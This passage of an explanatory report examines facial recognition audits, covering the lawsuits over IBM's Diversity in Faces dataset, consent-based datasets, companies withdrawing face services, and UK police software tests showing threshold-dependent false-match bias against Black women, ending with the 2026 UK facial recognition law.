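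IBM argued that the law exempts photographs. Judge Kocoras (2020), in *Vance v. IBM*, replied that measurements taken from a photograph are not themselves a photograph, and let most of the claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account of the facts is true, so the ruling did not establish that IBM had broken the law. The five suits ended as follows:

| Company | Outcome |
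|---|---|
| IBM | Both sides agreed to a dismissal |
| FaceFirst | Both sides agreed to a dismissal |
| Microsoft | Won in October 2022 |
| Amazon | Won in October 2022 |
| Google | Settled in October 2025 |

Inside Privacy, a legal blog, reports the agreements with IBM and FaceFirst but doesn't give their terms. Microsoft and Amazon won mainly because the Illinois law covers only conduct that takes place mostly in Illinois, and the judge found no sign that either company had downloaded or examined the dataset there.

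The companies had also made almost no use of Diversity in Faces. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Microsoft's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2022) describes two people working with Microsoft who downloaded it in February 2019. One, a contractor who needed photographs for comparing face recognition products, found the pictures too poor in quality and too unlike passport photos. The other, an intern studying how people judge whether two faces are similar, looked through the dataset for about half an hour and gave up because it did not have several pictures of the same person. Neither was interested in IBM's facial measurements. According to Perkins Coie's *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment in Illinois BIPA Lawsuits*, the two companies' reasons for rejecting the dataset included its lack of demographic balance. The dataset therefore reduced people's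 privacy while doing little or nothing to help these two companies improve fairness, though other researchers may have found it more useful.

The suit against Google lasted longest. In March 2024 Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed it, again because the Illinois law did not apply, but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Flickr Users Advance Google Privacy Suit Over IBM Photo Database* (2024) reported in December that Freeman had allowed two claims in the amended complaint to go ahead, that Google had collected biometric data without consent and that it had unjustly enriched itself. She rejected another claim, that Google had illegally profited from the data. MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025) reported on 10 October 2025 that the parties had settled on undisclosed terms.

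After five years of litigation, no court had decided whether a company may measure people's faces without their consent in order to make software fairer. A settlement is not an admission of guilt, and the wins for Microsoft and Amazon don't mean their conduct would have been lawful in Illinois.

### How much of this did the audit cause?

*Gender Shades* gave companies a reason to want more photographs of darker-skinned people, and IBM's researchers cited it. To that extent, the audit contributed to IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset. But IBM chose to use strangers' personal photos without asking anyone's permission and to make the photos difficult to remove.

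When Mojsilovic and Smith announced the dataset in June 2018, they wrote that IBM had cut its product's error rate nearly tenfold earlier that year. The improvement therefore did not depend on giving outsiders a million people's facial measurements, which IBM did months later. Mojsilovic and Smith did not say which photographs IBM had used to train the improved product, and some may also have come from Flickr.

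The practice predated the audit. Researchers had already built MegaFace, another huge face dataset, from the same Flickr collection. According to IGPA's *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*, a copy of a New York Times report, MegaFace contained nearly 700,000 people, including children whose mother had posted family snapshots years earlier. A company under pressure to diversify its data was likely to collect it the way the field already did. Auditors can't control that, but they can anticipate it and could publish advice on acceptable ways to collect data alongside their error rates.

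Raji and colleagues give a more extreme example from Zimbabwe, where a startup made a deal with the government to gather the faces of millions of citizens from sources including street cameras, financial systems, transport security and a national face database. They use the deal to show that a company can improve representation by exploiting the people it wants to represent, especially when those people have no say and get nothing in return. They don't link the deal to any audit.

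### Collecting diverse faces with consent

Diverse data are still necessary. If a benchmark leaves out a group, it can't show that a product fails for that group. Training data probably matter too, as NIST's results for algorithms developed in China suggest. Someone the police wrongly suspect because of a false match also suffers a serious loss of privacy.

Testing a product usually takes far fewer faces than training one. Buolamwini and Gebru needed little more than a thousand portraits to expose very large gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. Auditors looking for gaps of that size can therefore ask permission, even if a company training a new system would find it much harder. Measuring rare errors takes many more faces. NIST's study of false matches used photographs of millions of people, and no research team could realistically ask that many for consent.

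Newer datasets show that getting consent is practical on a moderate scale. Facebook's Casual Conversations, released in 2021, contains videos of about 3,000 paid participants, who stated their own age and gender instead of having someone guess. Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, released in November 2025, has about 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from around 80 countries and territories. These participants gave informed consent, were paid and can withdraw. Both datasets include many more people than CelebSET, which weakens the argument that audits have to rely on people who can't be reached.

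Consent doesn't remove every difficulty. People who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and someone who badly needs the money may not feel free to refuse. Withdrawals can still make one year's results hard to compare with the next. The purpose of the improved software also matters. Raji and colleagues warn that better coverage of a marginalised group can make that group easier to monitor and target. The volunteers in a dataset also can't consent for everyone else the software will later scan.

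## What companies and lawmakers did with the audits

Publishing an audit puts pressure on a company and lets others check the work, but it also helps the company tune its product to the test. Raji and colleagues call this the tension between transparency and overexposure, and add that audits can make companies wary of being tested. If auditors keep their test images private, companies can't train on them, but other researchers can't check the labels for mistakes.

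### Companies that closed access

In September 2019 IBM removed facial recognition from its publicly available API. After appearing in the 2018 retest, Kairos put its services behind what Raji and colleagues call "an expensive paywall". They think it was right that developers stopped building on products with known flaws, but they worry that large business customers may still be using software that outsiders can no longer afford to test, or can't access at all.

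The evidence in "Saving Face" is IBM's release notes and Kairos's price list, which show what changed but not why. IBM had also spent part of 2019 defending its Diversity in Faces dataset, and Kairos, a small firm, may have needed the money. The audits may have contributed to both companies' decisions, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Companies pulled back further in June 2020, during the protests over racism and policing in the United States. IBM left the facial recognition market. Amazon stopped police from using its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let police use its software until Congress regulated the technology. None of the three named an accuracy score at which sales to police could resume.

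The protests were the obvious trigger for the companies' promises, but the audits had also contributed. Amazon shareholders had already cited *Gender Shades* in asking the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited it in letters to federal agencies. The promises did not bind other companies. Buolamwini, Raji and their colleagues had not tested specialist suppliers such as NEC and Cognitec, whose software British police use.

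### What outsiders can still test

For *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025), Rondina, Vinci and colleagues looked for commercial products to audit that predicted both gender and age, offered some free tests and did not keep the images indefinitely. Only Amazon and Clarifai qualified. Microsoft no longer offered gender recognition, IBM had retired its service, and Face++ and Cognitec charged for use. Face++ also kept the images. The study comes from a 2023 conference, so it describes access at about that time.

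Some of these barriers came from the researchers' own privacy concerns, which will leave any auditor who shares them with fewer products to test. The researchers could have paid to use Face++, but that would have let the company keep face images of people with Down syndrome.

The audit was still worth doing, because it found errors that no audit based on skin type and binary gender would have found. Rondina and colleagues tested Amazon's and Clarifai's products on 200 pictures of people with Down syndrome and 200 of people without it. Both products got the gender right for 85% of the males with Down syndrome, compared with 94% (Amazon) and 97% (Clarifai) of the other males. They also labelled adults with Down syndrome as children more often than other adults. Nobody outside Microsoft or IBM could check whether those companies' software had made the same errors.

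### Should gender classification be audited at all?

Raji and colleagues argue that gender classification can do harm even when the software gives the answer its makers intended. If a shop's screen advertises tools to men and cosmetics to women, a more accurate classifier would make it better at stereotyping customers. A system with two categories has no correct label for a non-binary person, so no error rate can capture what is wrong with the result. By measuring how well companies classify gender and praising them for improving, auditors may help make the practice seem normal.

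This argument is uncomfortable for the people who made gender classification the best-known test of face software. They chose it because the products were on sale and the errors were easy to count. Testing something isn't the same as endorsing it, and the bad results gave critics a concrete reason to question the whole category. But the companies' most natural response was to build better gender classifiers, which people who object to the task wouldn't want.

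In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the parts of its Face service that inferred attributes such as gender, age and emotion, and acknowledged that customers could use such predictions to stereotype or discriminate against people. It kept the right to use these functions in its own accessibility products, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people.

Removing gender classification was a success for anyone who thinks strangers' software shouldn't guess their gender, and a better one than a lower error rate would have been. It also ended the series of outside tests on which CelebSET and its rerun depended. Losing those tests matters little where the function is really gone, since it can no longer misclassify anyone, but it does matter where the function survives in a form outsiders can't query directly, such as inside an app. Likewise, IBM's removal of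 its public service in 2019 would have reduced harm only to the extent that private customers lost it too.

### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a failure

Raji and colleagues object to bills that would make audit results the basis for accrediting face software or lifting a ban on it. They argue that an audit can "stall or halt deployment" but can't by itself justify it. They describe CelebSET as "a very low bar not to be caught tripping over".

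It is reasonable to give a failed audit more weight than a passed one. If software fails badly on darker-skinned women, a buyer has decisive evidence against it. A pass shows only that one tester found no large gap on the tasks, groups and pictures tested. The software may still fail on other people, or police may use it to scan people without good reason. Raji and colleagues therefore want evaluators to ask first whether the proposed use is acceptable at all.

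### Testing British police software

British police use face matching in three ways. In live recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. In officer-initiated recognition, an officer photographs someone with a phone and searches a database on the spot. In retrospective search, police take a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, and compare it with photographs of people they have arrested before. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, has tested at least four products for these uses:

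| Report | Software | Use tested |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | NEC NeoFace | All three uses, for the Metropolitan and South Wales forces |
| October 2025 | Cognitec FaceVACS | Retrospective search of the Police National Database |
| October 2025 | Idemia | Mainly retrospective search, for a planned national service |
| March 2026 | Corsight Apollo 4 | Live recognition |

For the NEC test, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) used pictures and street video of 405 volunteers, all film extras or police cadets, along with about 178,000 custody photographs. The laboratory reused this collection to test other products, including those from Idemia and Corsight. Unlike CelebSET, the collection wasn't scraped from a public website, so it would be harder for companies to train on and for outsiders to check.

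The retrospective part of the 2023 test measured only whether the software ranked the person in the picture first when that person was in the database. The software did so in every search, so Mansfield judged it equitable. But police also search for people who aren't in the database. NeoFace applied no minimum score to retrospective searches, so in those cases it would still return a list of the closest faces, all of them the wrong person.

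Mansfield did record how high those wrong matches scored. Seventeen volunteers had wrong matches scoring at least 0.56, and 11 of them were Black, although Black volunteers accounted for only 26% of the searches. This result appears in the report's discussion but not in its key findings on retrospective search. The police summary, the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, states that there was "no demographic performance variation" in retrospective search. That is correct for the one measure used, but readers could easily assume it also covers false matches.

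The live test did count false matches, but at the software's default threshold of 0.6 only seven volunteers had one, none of them white. Seven people are too few to establish a difference between groups, and the study's rules counted any difference that wasn't statistically significant as equitable. This rule makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. The software also spotted 83% of the Black women on the watchlist, compared with 90% of everyone else on it. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance if the groups really fared the same, was 0.051. The cutoff for significance was 0.05, so the software narrowly passed.

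At lower thresholds Black volunteers had significantly more false matches, and Mansfield advised police to stay at 0.6 or above where they could. The trade publication ID Tech Wire concluded that "bias was eliminated from the system", while the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) said the report confirmed significant race and sex biases that police could reduce by changing the settings. Big Brother Watch was closer to the truth about false matches, because a setting that hides a disparity, or makes it too rare to measure, doesn't remove it from the software.

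### The bias in the national search system

Police make about 25,000 retrospective searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec software used for these searches. The software ranked the right person first in 99.91% of searches, a nearly perfect result by the measure used for retrospective search in 2023. This time the laboratory also searched for people who weren't in the database and counted how often the software returned someone above a given threshold. The table gives both results as percentages.

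| Threshold | Right person found | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database produced a false match about 10% of the time. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so a test that reported race and gender separately would have missed most of the problem. The photographs were fairly good and taken with the subjects' cooperation, so CCTV stills may give different rates.

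A false match can make a suspect of the wrong person in the database. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be affected if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests it used, but 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.7. The real proportion would probably differ, because the test database held equal numbers of people from each group and the police database doesn't.

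The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published with the report that December, said the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It also said that, at the setting police use, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, the range where false matches were most unequal between groups.

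Police leaders had known about the bias since September 2024, according to DESIblitz. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that forces had successfully argued against a more accurate setting because it gave them fewer potential suspects. Their complaint had some basis, since at a threshold of 0.9 the software made no false matches in the test but missed about 8% of the people it should have found. Someone has to decide how many missed suspects are acceptable to keep one innocent person from coming under suspicion, and an accuracy test can't settle that. The police got the setting they wanted while the public, and even the data protection regulator, didn't know there was a choice to make. The regulator asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity", DIGIT reported.

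An outside auditor probably could not have found this fault. Rondina and colleagues had ruled out Cognitec's software because of the cost, and the Police National Database has no public API for submitting test pictures. An official tester gets much better access, but the body that commissions the test may control when the result is made public.

### Human checks and the choice of whom to scan

In response to the Cognitec results, the Home Office bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the police reissued their training and guidance. Both also relied on trained staff and an investigator to look at every possible match and seek other evidence before acting, a safeguard the laboratory had not tested.

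The inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, some investigators didn't know that a match was a lead, not evidence, and some made too few further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. Police commissioners had said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design", according to DIGIT. The inspectors' findings support the commissioners' point about luck.

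Even software that works equally well on everyone can add to unequal policing. The 2023 test found NeoFace's officer-initiated search equitable because it always identified the right person. According to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), South Wales officers scanned 271 people this way in 2025. Ethnic minorities made up 24% of them, compared with about 7% of the area's population and 11% of those arrested. The comparison with arrests is more informative, though arrests may reflect biased policing too. A benchmark can't measure this disparity, because it arises before the software processes a face.

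Low error rates don't prove that a system is useful either. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial on London's railways and had one false match, but made no arrests as a direct result of the technology. The government prefers to cite Croydon, where a pilot with fixed cameras led to 173 arrests.

### The law announced in November 2026

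On 4 November 2026 the British government announced a law on police facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) would require independent testing of police technologies for bias by age, gender and race. Police could use facial recognition only where it is proportionate and based on intelligence. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules.

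This design is close to what Raji and colleagues wanted, because testing is one requirement among several and a regulator can still object to how police use a product that passes. But the required tests could miss groups such as people with disabilities.

The government's wording is less careful. In December 2025 the Home Office said that police could use the replacement algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation". Eleven months later it called a new retrospective algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The first statement describes a test result at specific settings. No benchmark could support the second claim, least of all one that left out people of mixed ethnicity when it compared groups. Raji and colleagues had warned about this use of audits.

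There is still a good case for setting pass marks. A regulator who can't point to a number will struggle to refuse a product, and a company can't comply with a standard that nobody has defined. Measured differences have also had legal force. US regulators barred a retailer from using facial recognition in its stores for five years, partly because false matches were more common in Black and Asian neighbourhoods, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The companies that Buolamwini and Gebru named later cut their error rates, and after the laboratory's test, the British government bought a new search algorithm that police forces can start using in 2027. Neither would probably have happened if auditors had only objected to face recognition in general.

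Raji and colleagues call audits necessary, so they can accept nearly all of this. They object only to treating a pass as permission to use the technology. Whoever sets a pass mark also has to specify which error it limits. The ACLU of Florida points out that an algorithm with a 98% true positive rate overall can still have a false positive rate several times higher for Black men than for white men. The Cognitec software would have passed a test that measured only the overall true positive rate.

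The auditors later considered who should conduct audits and what should follow from them. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) called for mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of key findings, and a formal way to report harm. They also wanted the people most at risk of harm to take part, and suggested that auditors might need accreditation. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) examined how audits work in fields such as finance and environmental regulation, and concluded that audits were unlikely to make companies accountable unless institutions gave outsiders a real role.

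The British government's announcement of its plans did not mention a right for outside researchers to test police systems, and so far the police and the Home Office have commissioned the laboratory's tests themselves. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would judge whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, how national standards would emerge, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November.
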